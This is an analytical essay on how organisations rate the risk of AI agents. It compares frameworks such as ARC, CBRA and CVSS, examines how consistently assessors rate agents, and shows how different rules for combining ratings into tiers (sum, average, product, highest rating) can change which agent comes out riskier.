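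Once an organisation has rated some agents, it can test fairly easily whether its axes are independent by calculating how strongly the ratings on each pair correlate. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) includes a correlation matrix for this purpose, covering ratings of companion chatbot risks on properties such as plausibility, probability and severity. The matrix supports treating these properties as distinct, even though plausibility and probability sound similar.

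Hossain and colleagues call their five axes orthogonal, meaning independent, but they report that the ratings are positively correlated across malicious skills. They present this as an advantage because the ranking then hardly depends on the weights. For example, the average score for skills that plant false memories is 6.65 with their weights and 6.59 with equal weights. But the correlation also suggests that some of the axes measure the same thing.

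Instruction hijacking and chain amplification look especially close. Their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, are identical in five of the seven categories of malicious skill and differ by at most 0.2 points in the other two. Leaving out chain amplification and rescaling the score keeps the seven categories in the same order, except that two pairs become ties. Skills that expose data would still score as medium.

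The assessor may cause some of the overlap. One language model rates all five axes in the same evaluation, and after judging a skill easy to hijack, it may rate the skill as dangerous on the other axes too, as people do. Before dropping an axis because of a correlation, an organisation should have different assessors rate the two axes separately for a few agents. Category averages can also hide individual skills where the two ratings differ.

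Hossain and colleagues handle a different overlap by reducing weights. Data sensitivity and irreversibility often rise and fall with the impact metrics in CVSS, so these two get a weight of 1.5 while the other three get 2. This keeps the information and limits double counting, but it doesn't reduce the assessor's work.

An axis is not worth adding if nobody can measure it, which rules out some attractive ones. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) discuss a scheme by Engin and Hand that tracks a system's decision authority, process autonomy and accountability, and adds controls when the system crosses a threshold. They find the idea appealing but think the quantities and thresholds are hard to determine in practice.

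The assessment method also affects what an assessor can observe. Hossain and colleagues' model reads a skill's instructions, code and settings without running it. This is enough to show that a skill deletes emails, but the assessor can only infer what it does with unusual inputs. An axis for how much an agent's behaviour varies would need repeated trial runs. The company may be able to run these for an agent that pays invoices, but probably not for all 300 agents.

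### ARC's twelve axes on seven agents

Liu and colleagues rate seven typical agents to illustrate ARC, so we can try the tests on a whole list. The physical agent is something like a self-driving car, the coding assistant is a simple autocomplete tool, and the knowledge assistant answers questions from documents. In the table, two axes share a row if they have the same ratings for all seven agents.

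| Axis | Autonomous agent | Coding assistant | Decision support | Physical agent | Knowledge assistant | Tool-using agent | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope; aggregation risk | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority; reversibility | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| System reach; data egress paths | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
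| Blast radius | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control authority | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tier | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The twelve axes produce only nine different patterns of ratings across these agents. For three pairs of axes, you can predict an agent's rating on one from its rating on the other: system reach and data egress, action authority and reversibility, and decision scope and aggregation risk.

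Even fewer axes are enough to work out the tiers. In all seven cases the tier equals the agent's highest rating, and three axes (data sensitivity, system reach and autonomy) give the same result as all twelve. Three is the minimum because three of the agents have no 3s on the same axis. Decision support has a 3 only on data sensitivity, the tool-using agent only on system reach and data egress, and the physical agent only on autonomy, action authority, reversibility and blast radius. Choosing one axis from each agent's 3s gives eight different sets that would work.

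Data sensitivity is the only one of the twelve axes whose removal, on its own, would change any agent's tier. Without it, decision support would fall from Tier 3 to Tier 2. For each of the other eleven, at least one other axis produces the same tiers.

Any agent at the top level of ARC's separate autonomy scale is in Tier 3, whatever its other ratings. The autonomous and physical agents are both at that level. For these seven agents at least, the separate scale could therefore replace the autonomy axis in the set of three.

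When the highest rating determines the tier, an additional axis can raise an agent's tier but never lower it. This can put an agent in too high a tier, as seems to have happened with the coding assistant. It gets a 1 on ten axes and a 2 on persistence and data sensitivity, because it remembers the current session and can see confidential code. Those two ratings put it in Tier 2, which requires safeguards such as a kill switch. But in a separate table of ways to deploy coding assistants, Liu and colleagues expect this kind of autocomplete tool to be in Tier 1. Tier 1 seems right, since the tool only makes suggestions and a developer has to accept each one.

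None of the twelve axes distinguishes the coding assistant from the knowledge assistant, although Liu and colleagues clearly think that the two need different safeguards. For example, a coding assistant can recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then publish a malicious one under that name. ARC covers such risks with its 20 factors for coding assistants, which influence the recommended controls but not the tier. This is better than adding a thirteenth axis that would be irrelevant to the other six types of agent.

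These findings are quite tentative because the seven profiles are invented and describe typical agents rather than real ones. The profiles can't show that the other nine axes are useless. Control authority, for example, never reaches 3 because none of the seven directs a fleet of agents. A company that runs such fleets could find it the most informative axis on the list.

Axes that match in this sample could also diverge in a larger one. An agent that books hotel rooms with free cancellation has full authority to make transactions, but people can easily reverse them. An agent that publishes press releases only creates content, but nobody can take a release back once newspapers have printed it. An agent that reads a single customer database and emails the customers has a short reach, but data can easily leave through its emails.

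Changing one debatable rating out of 84 is enough to change the result. The transaction agent is rated 1 on action authority, the level for agents that only read or advise. But Liu and colleagues describe such agents as executing purchases and payments, and in their rubric full authority to execute transactions is a 3. With a 3, the agent would move to Tier 3 and action authority would no longer match reversibility. Data sensitivity, system reach and autonomy would then give the wrong tier for this agent, so action authority would have to replace autonomy.

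Finally, ratings can inform the choice of safeguards as well as the tier. A high rating for system reach is a reason to narrow the agent's credentials, and a high rating for data egress is a reason to filter what it sends out. Even if the two ratings always match, both are useful when the company chooses safeguards axis by axis, but one is redundant if the company uses them only to set the tier.

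### Three questions at Dayos

Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, needed far fewer ratings. Before its IT ticketing agent went live, Dayos sorted the tickets using three questions, on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. It replaced its ticketing software with the agent over 45 days, which cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent does |
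|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

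Each tier determines what the agent may do, so it is easy to see why the ratings matter. An assessor using ARC makes thirteen ratings to choose among three sets of safeguards.

Dayos may need fewer than three questions. In its published tiers, severity rises as reversibility falls, from low and fully reversible to high and hardly reversible. Either one would sort the tickets the same way, unless some types of ticket don't fit the pattern, such as a trivial change that nobody can undo. The tier descriptions don't mention the feasibility of human review, though it may have decided some borderline cases.

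The sorting also depends on how someone labels a ticket. Access requests are in Tier 1 and changes to permissions are in Tier 3, but giving a colleague access to a folder is both. Someone who wants permissions they shouldn't have could describe the change as an access request. Another axis wouldn't help, because Dayos would need a clearer boundary between the two types of ticket or a rule that uncertain ones go to the higher tier.

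IMDA's case study is good evidence that a company can run an agent on three questions. It is weaker evidence that those questions sort tickets correctly, because it reports the savings but no error rates.

### The case for long lists

A long list is useful because it reminds assessors to look at things they would otherwise forget, and it covers rare agents that they would misjudge with a short list. For example, an assessor who rates only autonomy, privilege and blast radius might never ask whether the invoice agent can send email, but would probably check if they had to fill in a row on data egress.

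Khoo and colleagues show how to get this benefit without letting every item affect the result. Their Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, from Singapore, shares the initials ARC with the framework by Liu and colleagues. It starts from a long register of risks, each linked to something an agent has or can do, such as web access. The organisation rates every applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and deals only with those that reach a threshold on both.

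They try this on two invented agents. For the first, which researches topics on the web, 38 risks apply. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and they require 17 controls. For the second, which builds and launches web apps, 48 risks apply and 25 remain. The company with the second agent chose a lower threshold for likelihood, so the difference between 10 and 25 is partly due to its caution.

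In this framework, people use the long list to look for risks and two short scales to make decisions about them. But the research agent then needs 76 ratings, two for each applicable risk, which is more than six times as many as on ARC's twelve axes. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping a risk in the register only if academic research or an industry case supports it. This rule gives the organisation a reason to remove entries, although it will delay adding dangers that nobody has documented yet.

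Rare cases are harder, because an axis can be useless for almost every agent but vital for one. Suppose only one of the company's 300 agents directs other agents. Rating control authority for all 300 would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Asking "Does this agent direct any others?" first would take perhaps 30 seconds per agent, or two and a half hours in total, and only the agent that does would need the full rating.

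The invoice agent's company could treat most of its doubtful axes this way. It would rate a few axes for every agent and use yes-or-no questions to decide whether any others apply. If it records the answers, it will also learn which questions never get a yes. It should be careful about deleting those, because a future agent may need one, and keeping a few adds only 30 seconds per question.

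## Setting levels that different assessors apply alike

Suppose two people in the company rate the invoice agent's autonomy on ARC's three levels. One picks the top level, for agents with no real-time oversight, because nobody looks at small payments until the evening. The other picks the middle level, for agents that act while people can intervene, because a person must approve every payment above 5,000 euros. ARC puts an agent in its top tier if any rating reaches the top level, so this agent's safeguards depend on which of them rates it.

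Every extra axis gives assessors another chance to disagree. If two assessors agree on 80% of ratings on each axis, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every rating for 51% of agents with three axes, 21% with seven and 7% with twelve. Real disagreements probably cluster on agents that are hard to rate, so these figures may be too low.

Two assessors can agree 80% of the time by chance. If each rates nine agents in ten as low risk but picks them at random, they will agree on 82% of agents on average. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

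### Georgetown's experiment

In late 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested whether different people would assign the same levels to AI systems. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 people made 1,831 classifications using four frameworks. CSET recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. Participants read short descriptions of systems, such as a missile defence system, an iceberg detector and a program that plays Go, and picked a level on each axis.

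In the first round, 182 people used Framework A, and CSET randomly chose which of them also saw a rubric, a table summarising the levels. In the second round, it randomly assigned 179 people to Frameworks B, C and D, all with rubrics. Aiken calls a rating consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had chosen. Three to five experts usually rated each system, and they didn't always agree either.

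| Framework | Axes | Autonomy levels | Systems | Consistent and accurate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no rubric | 2: autonomy, impact | High, medium, low, none | 15 | Under 22% |
| A, with rubric | 2: autonomy, impact | High, medium, low, none | 15 | More than without the rubric, but under 44% |
| B | 2: autonomy, impact | Significant, some, minimal | 8 | Under 44% |
| C | 2: autonomy, impact | Action, decision, perception | 8 | 44% |
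| D | 9, including autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none | 7 | 48% |

The rubric's effect is one of the more trustworthy results because respondents were randomly assigned to see it or not. Without it, the average respondent matched the experts on 43% of ratings, significantly fewer than with it. But even with the rubric, respondents didn't apply the vaguest levels consistently. When they rated the autonomy of a search-and-rescue system, any two of them agreed only 28% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels.

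Framework A is harder to compare with the others because assessors used it in a different round, on a different set of systems. The questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* shows that B and C had shorter definitions of autonomy, one fewer autonomy level and three worked examples that A lacked. Any of these differences could have helped.

Comparing B and C is cleaner, since they define every level in the same words and differ only in the names of the autonomy levels. Aiken concludes that descriptive names like "action" and "decision" help people rate autonomy. But C's advantage over B came mainly from impact, where the two frameworks were identical, and the test covered only eight systems, so the advantage may well be due to chance. *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a shorter account on the OECD's website, mentions only "some evidence" for descriptive names,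 which seems about right.

The difference in consistency between impact and autonomy ratings is much clearer. With Framework C, ratings were consistent for five of eight systems on impact but only two of eight on autonomy. With Framework D, they were consistent for five of seven on impact and one of seven on autonomy. That one system was a program that predicts drug interactions, and 76% of respondents rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts had rated it as low. The average person using Framework C matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings, compared with at most a third by guessing.

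Experience may not close the gap. CSET also got answers from 11 US government staff, whose ratings were consistent for 57% of impact questions and 29% of autonomy questions, but that sample is far too small to be conclusive.

Some of the agreement on impact may also come from shared assumptions. The experts saw minimal risk in a tool that scores the quality of face images, but 64% of respondents said it put fundamental rights at risk. That was one percentage point short of the level that counted as consistent.

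Framework D's result shows that nine axes don't necessarily produce more disagreement than two. Some of its axes were easy to rate, such as the system's industry. Others were too hard to rate from only a short description, and for three systems, ratings of how the data were structured were no better than random. On autonomy and impact alone, 29% of the ratings made with D were accurate, compared with 44% of those made with C.

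The experiment took place about two years before ChatGPT came out, and none of the systems was a language-model agent. Most did one thing with a fixed amount of human involvement. The invoice agent's autonomy changes with the size of the payment, so it is probably harder to rate than an iceberg detector, although the experiment can't confirm that.

### Newer studies of agents

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people rating the risk of today's agents, but several studies have measured something similar. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks on how far AI could automate them and how much human involvement was feasible. Alpha was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement, even with extra reviews where ratings were too far apart.

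In *DelegationBench* (2026), three people read 156 scenarios and decided what an agent should do. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.44 when they chose among four responses, including acting, asking and refusing, and 0.54 when the researchers counted only whether the agent should act. Merging levels can therefore improve agreement, but it makes the rating less informative. Confidence was not a reliable sign of agreement. One of the three gave the top confidence score to 155 scenarios but chose the same response as each of the others only 65% to 69% of the time.

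People can agree much more closely on autonomy levels. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted developers' written answers about how much AI autonomy they would accept into defined levels. Two researchers independently recoded 67 sets of answers, and agreement across all three codings, measured by alpha, was 0.93. Their task was easier than an assessor's because they knew the levels well and only had to classify written answers, but the result shows that it is possible to rate autonomy levels consistently.

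The evidence that assessors see may matter as much as the wording of the levels. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into eight levels by how well their developers have engineered them for safety and reliability. A panel of three language models rates up to 40 capabilities from a selection of each agent's files. A second panel given the same files assigned the same level to 27 of 30 agents. When the selection of files also changed, the levels matched for only 11 of 22 agents, no better than chance.

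Where both panels of judges gave a rating, they still agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.81. But a panel that hadn't seen the relevant file often gave no rating, and one missing rating could hold an agent at a lower level. The company can avoid this by giving every assessor the same permission list, settings and logs. Its staff probably won't match the 27 out of 30, though, because the judges were nearly all copies of one model following the same instructions.

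Agreement also varied widely between capabilities. Alpha was only 0.37 for whether an agent keeps untrusted input separate from its instructions, which matters to a company whose agent reads email from strangers. The conventional cut-off is 0.667.

Dividing the work by axis may help too. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each expert filled in certain fields for all 30 agents instead of every field for a few agents. A second person reviewed the entries, and only 37 of 1,350 had discrepancies. Many fields were plain facts such as release dates, and checking an answer is easier than producing one, so this is weak evidence of how well people would agree on a risk rating. But if one person at the company rates autonomy for all 300 agents, any strictness or leniency will at least affect them all alike.

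### Experienced assessors disagree too

Security staff have used CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, for years. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use it at work to score four flaws each. Respondents split about 60 to 40 on "scope", a metric since dropped from CVSS, for all five of the flaws examined.

Another metric records whether an attack needs a user to do something. In one type of attack, the victim only has to visit a web page where the attacker has planted code. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as doing something, but only 58% of participants agreed. When the victim had to click on a malicious link, 76% said the attack needed a user.

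Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. About 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 repeated scores (43%) changed band. Differences between assessors can't explain these changes, because each participant's scores were compared with their own earlier ones.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics and flaws that experts found troublesome, so CVSS as a whole is probably more consistent than they found. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, but assessors who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read it, and the guidance on hard cases was scattered across three documents. The company should therefore put its guidance on hard cases on the form, next to the relevant level.

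Better wording won't help if the assessor has already decided what the score should be. One participant admitted choosing a value arbitrarily to force a low score. A team that wants to avoid outside validation for its agent has a stronger motive to do this.

Legal categories can be just as unclear. In *AI Act* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify companies' AI systems under the draft EU law, 106 of them according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). It found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk but couldn't decide about the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Two assessors would probably differ most on the cases that one team couldn't settle, though the study didn't test whether assessors agree. The appliedAI Institute also attributes the undecided cases to missing information about some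 systems, which clearer law wouldn't supply.

Once the law was in force, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 628 German start-ups by their riskiest use of AI and couldn't reach a conclusion for 69 of them, or 11%. The drop from 40% in the first study is encouraging, but it can't be attributed entirely to the clearer law, because the second study covered different companies and used language models to help. The European Commission has since drafted guidance with sample systems from various sectors, as Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) describes, and offers a short checklist alongside it.

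Clearer wording cannot resolve some disagreements between assessors. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.20, so they agreed less than chance would predict. They understood the question but held different views about what AI should do. Assessors are likely to disagree in the same way if they have to judge whether an agent's autonomy is "appropriate". It is better to ask them what the agent can do and let management decide what is acceptable.

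### A payment agent at the lowest level

Even the people who write a rubric can misapply it. Liu and colleagues give their example transaction agent a 1 on action authority, although their rubric calls for a 3. Correcting the rating would move the agent from medium to high risk, because a single 3 is enough to do that. The agent's total would rise only from 15 to 17 and its average from 1.25 to 1.42, which is still below the 1.5 that ARC treats as a sign of medium risk.

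Liu and colleagues may have had in mind an agent that only prepares payments for a person to approve, but that fits poorly with their remark that most such agents execute actions autonomously. They may also just have made a mistake. They acknowledge that users will interpret the levels differently, and a busy project manager is at least as likely as Liu and colleagues to depart from the rubric.

The wording of the levels also leaves room for disagreement. The top level is for "full transaction execution authority", but the invoice agent needs approval for payments above 5,000 euros. One assessor could reasonably decide that this isn't "full" authority and choose the middle level, for agents that create or modify content. Another could object that a payment isn't content and choose the top level. The three levels progress from reading to writing to paying, and none clearly covers partial authority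 to pay.

### Replacing "full authority" with a number

The company could replace "full" with an amount. Suppose, as before, that it can bear an unrecoverable loss of 50,000 euros and gets back half of any money sent wrongly. Then 100,000 euros of wrong payments would bring it to its limit.

| Level | ARC's wording | The company's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read-only or advisory | The agent's credentials don't let it change, send or pay anything |
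| 2 | Create or modify content | They let it change records, send messages or pay out up to 100,000 euros per working day |
| 3 | Full transaction execution authority | They let it pay out more than 100,000 euros per working day |

An assessor can now look up the daily limit in the payment service's settings. The invoice agent has no daily limit, so it is at level 3. Approval rules don't count here because they belong under autonomy. Limits written only in the agent's instructions don't count either. If the assessor can't find out whether there is a limit, the agent stays at level 3 until someone shows that there is one.

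Capping the agent at 400,000 euros a day would leave it at level 3. A cap of 100,000 would lower it to level 2, but the agent could then pay only about 100 of its 320 invoices a day. The form should also cover a few hard cases, such as whether refunds count as payments and what to do when two agents share a credential.

Before rating all 300 agents, two people could separately rate the same ten, using the same documents. With seven axes at ten minutes each, this would take each person about 12 hours, compared with 350 hours for all 300. Ten agents are enough to reveal a badly worded axis but not to measure agreement precisely. If the two people agree on eight of the ten, their true rate of agreement could be from about 45% to 97%.

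The numeric threshold also has drawbacks. An agent with a limit of 99,000 euros gets a lower rating than one with 101,000, although the difference hardly matters. A team could split one agent into two with limits of 60,000 each, and both would be at level 2 even though together they could pay out 120,000. The threshold also covers only money. An agent that can sign a ten-year lease but can't make payments would be at level 2, although an assessor using the vaguer wording "full transaction execution authority" might well have chosen level 3.

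The company could let assessors raise a rating above the one the threshold gives, but never lower it, as long as they write down why. Assessors will use this freedom differently, so some of the inconsistency will come back. But the company can review their reasons, and if several assessors raise ratings because of contracts, it will know that the definition of level 3 should include contracts.

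## Combining the ratings into one tier

Two assessors who agree on every rating can still put the same agent in different tiers if they combine the ratings by different rules. For example, two hypothetical agents are rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on privilege, autonomy and persistence. A payroll agent can pay everyone's salary, but a person approves each payment and the agent keeps nothing between sessions, so it gets 3, 1 and 1. A scheduling assistant can change colleagues' calendars, works alone within limits and keeps a few notes, so it gets 2, 2 and 2.

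| Rule | Payroll agent | Scheduling assistant | Which one comes out riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 6 | Scheduling assistant |
| Average | 1.67 | 2 | Scheduling assistant |
| Product | 3 | 8 | Scheduling assistant |
| Highest rating | 3 | 2 | Payroll agent |

Most companies would probably want stricter safeguards around salaries than around calendars. That favours the highest-rating rule here, but the rule also has problems when a framework has many axes.

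### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

The sum, the average and the product all treat the levels as quantities, so the results depend on the numbers the company assigns, and the definition of "high" doesn't determine those numbers. If the company numbers its levels 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the payroll agent's sum becomes 7 while the scheduling assistant's stays at 6. Their order reverses, even though "high" is still above "medium" and neither agent has changed. With 1, 2 and 10, the order of the products also reverses, with 10 for the payroll agent and 8 for the scheduling assistant.

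Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses Stevens's classification of scales to explain the problem. On an ordinal scale, such as school grades, people can only compare values. On an interval scale, such as temperature, they can also add and subtract, and on a ratio scale, such as weight, they can also multiply and divide. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a critique of IT security ratings, suggests replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters A to E. Nobody would try to multiply B by C, even though the letters carry the same information as the numbers.

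Multiplication works when the inputs are quantities. In the estimate of the invoice agent's worst-case loss, for example, twice as many payments mean twice the loss. Multiplying "medium autonomy" by "high privilege" has no comparable meaning, because these ratings are not quantities.

Adding ranks can also be reasonable if each level stands for a fixed multiple of the one below. Krisper describes how ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, rates a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and adds the three ranks. Suppose each step up in rank means ten times the likelihood or ten times the loss. Ranks of 1 and 3 then represent the same average loss as ranks of 2 and 2, and both pairs add up to 4. Multiplying the ranks would give 3 and 4, which wrongly rates one risk above the other. The right operation therefore depends on how the levels relate to real quantities,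 and nobody knows that for axes like autonomy.

The highest-rating rule uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them all in the same way doesn't change which rating is highest. But it treats a 3 on one axis as about as serious as a 3 on another.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a risk level in each cell. Anthony Cox's 2008 critique showed that such tables can rank risks in the wrong order. One of Cox's examples, as Krisper retells it, compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. The first leak spills one ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent". The first is "negligible" in severity, which makes it a medium risk, while the second is at least "marginal", which makes it a high risk. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds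 a week, over five times as much as the second.

The same could happen with agents. An agent that overpays 200 refunds a day by 5 euros each loses 5,000 euros in a working week. One that sends a single 500-euro payment to the wrong account each week loses a tenth of that, but an assessor who looks at the size of each error will rate its error as more severe.

Cox set out three conditions for a risk matrix. Every risk in the top class should be greater than every risk in the bottom class. A small change in the inputs shouldn't move a risk from the bottom class directly to the top. Risks of about the same size should be in the same class. Cox proved that a matrix can't meet these conditions perfectly. He also proved that only one arrangement is acceptable for a matrix with three equal bands on each side and three risk levels.

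| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium likelihood | Low | Medium | Medium |
| High likelihood | Low | Medium | High |

Multiplying the ranks reproduces this table if products up to 3 count as low, 4 and 6 as medium, and 9 as high. Adding the ranks can't reproduce it, because low plus high and medium plus medium both equal 4 but belong in different classes. The highest-rating rule departs furthest from the table, because it puts five of the nine cells in the top class instead of one.

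This is a reason to multiply the ratings, but only for a company that cares about average loss. Cox's table puts a rare catastrophe in the lowest class, even one that could leave the company struggling to pay wages. A company that classifies agents to avoid ruin might prefer the highest-rating rule, even though that rule fails Cox's test.

When likelihood falls as severity rises, ranking risks at random can beat using a risk matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and count as high above 0.5. A simple two-by-two matrix rates a risk low if neither is high and medium if one is. A risk with 0.40 and 0.35 is therefore rated low, with an average loss of 0.14, while a risk with 0.65 and 0.10 is rated medium, with an average loss of only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every risk rated medium has a lower average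 loss than every risk rated low.

Agents may well follow this pattern, because a sensible company gives its most powerful agents the least freedom. Autonomy would then fall as privilege rises, and a combined score could be most misleading at companies that manage their agents best.

Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges of real values, use these to simulate possible losses, and compare the losses with what the organisation can tolerate. This is often practical for the money an invoice agent can lose. It is harder for the disclosure of customer records, and the probability of a successful forgery would still be a guess. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined the correlation problem using data on infections from tainted blood, think a matrix can still help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. A company with 300 agents probably needs something as coarse as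 a matrix for most of them, and proper loss estimates for the few that handle a lot of money.

### What happens when a framework adds axes

Adding axes has very different effects under different rules. In the next table, an agent has one top rating and the lowest rating on every other axis. The last column shows how many agents would reach the top tier under the highest-rating rule if each axis had an independent 10% chance of a top rating.

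| Axes | Sum (maximum) | Average | Product (maximum) | Agents in the top tier under the highest-rating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 (9) | 1.67 | 3 (27) | 27% |
| 7 | 9 (21) | 1.29 | 3 (2,187) | 52% |
| 12 | 14 (36) | 1.17 | 3 (531,441) | 72% |

The percentages come from the chance that an agent gets no top ratings, which is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of axes. With twelve axes, only 28% of agents get none. The company would send most of its agents for the strictest checks, even though none had become more dangerous.

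Averaging has the opposite effect. With three axes, a single top rating is enough to lift the average above 1.5, but with twelve it takes four. Each new axis on which the payroll agent rates low makes its authority over salaries count for less in the average.

Each added axis makes the sum larger, so the company has to reset its cut-offs whenever it adds one. The lowest possible total on twelve axes is 12, which is more than the highest possible total on three. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* describes a security product for agents that works in a similar way. The product gives each detected risk 10 points if it is low, 25 if medium, 50 if high and 100 if critical, then adds up the points. An agent with 75 to 149 points is a high risk, so three medium risks or eight low ones put an agent in the same class as one critical risk. If the vendor updates the product to detect more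 kinds of risk, scores can only go up.

As axes are added, the range of possible scores grows fastest when the ratings are multiplied. If one axis is rated 3, the maximum, and the rest are rated 1, the product is a ninth of the highest possible score with three axes and a negligible fraction of it with twelve. This may explain Krisper's observation that methods that multiply ratings tend to use only two or three factors, while those that add them tend to use more.

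Real axes are correlated, which changes the percentages a good deal. If the same 10% of agents got the top rating on every axis, 10% would reach the top tier however many axes there were. As an intermediate case, suppose a tenth of agents are powerful and have a 55% chance of a top rating on each axis, while the rest have a 5% chance. The overall chance per axis is still 10%, but the share in the top tier is now 22% with three axes and 51% with twelve. Negative correlation raises the share. With ten axes at 10% each, if no agent had two top ratings, every agent would have exactly one and all of them would be in the top tier.

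ARC's examples show some of this clustering. Of the 84 ratings Liu and colleagues give their seven typical agents, 11 (13%) are 3s. If the ratings were independent, about 81% of agents would have at least one 3. Only four of the seven (57%) do, because two agents account for eight of the 3s. Seven invented agents are too few to measure a correlation, but the direction is as expected.

A company could soften the highest-rating rule by requiring two top ratings. If the ratings were independent, 3% of agents would reach the top tier with three axes and 34% with twelve, so the share would still depend heavily on the number of axes. The payroll agent would also drop out of the top tier, because it has only one 3.

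### CBRA multiplies four ratings

The Cloud Security Alliance multiplies the ratings for criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact. Its text mentions a five-point scale, but the printed scale has three points: 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Scores therefore range from 1 to 81. The invoice agent might score as follows.

| Axis | Low | High | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Convenience features | Revenue, safety, security or legal obligations depend on it | 2, because staff could pay invoices by hand |
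| Autonomy | Makes recommendations that a person reviews | Chains tools, starts other agents or adapts between sessions | 2, because it acts alone only up to a limit |
| Permissions | Reads a narrow set of harmless data | Can change live systems or impersonate users | 3, because it can move company money |
| Impact | Isolation and easy rollback limit any single failure | Damage spreads widely and is hard to undo | 2, because about half the money comes back |

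The score is 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24. Other assessors could defend different ratings. The Alliance advises raising criticality for AI used in payments, which would make the score 36. Someone who also rated impact 3, because the agent could empty the account, would get 54. Someone who considered the payment permission narrow and well guarded might get 16. Changing three ratings by one step each can therefore more than triple the score, from 16 to 54.

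None of these numbers can be converted into a tier, because the Alliance publishes no cut-offs. Its example of a high-risk agent, one that can change who has access to live systems, is rated 3, 2, 3 and 3. The Alliance prints the product as 48, but it is 54, and no four ratings from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview from the Cloud Security Alliance two weeks earlier, contains the same figure. The mistake is minor, but without cut-offs a reader can't tell how close either number is to the edge of a tier.

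Gamut, a vendor, fills that gap with its *ACRS*, which also multiplies four three-level ratings of much the same properties. Scores below 9 are low risk, scores from 9 to just under 37 are medium, and scores of 37 or more are high. With these cut-offs, the invoice agent is a medium risk at 16, 24 or 36 and a high risk at 54.

The cut-offs also make the top tier very hard to reach. Only five of the 81 possible combinations of ratings score 37 or more, and each has at least three 3s and no 1. The highest-rating rule would put 65 of the 81 in the top tier. An agent with the top rating for criticality, permissions and impact but the lowest for autonomy scores 27, which makes it medium risk. That makes sense if the people approving its actions review them carefully. If they don't, the company has put a very powerful agent in the middle tier because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

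The Alliance multiplies the ratings so that small improvements to permissions or guardrails can lower the total score considerably, which rewards teams for making them. This incentive is useful, but the size of the drop in score has little to do with how much the risk falls. Requiring approval for every payment might lower the invoice agent's autonomy from 2 to 1 and its score from 24 to 12, but the score would halve whether the approvers caught nine forgeries in ten or one in ten. Krisper similarly objects that a slight change in a property near the border between two levels can halve the product.

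### ARC uses the highest rating

ARC appears to use both the average and the highest rating. An agent is low risk if all its ratings are 1 and their average is below 1.5. It is medium risk if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and high risk if any rating is 3. An agent rated fully autonomous on the separate five-level autonomy scale is also high risk.

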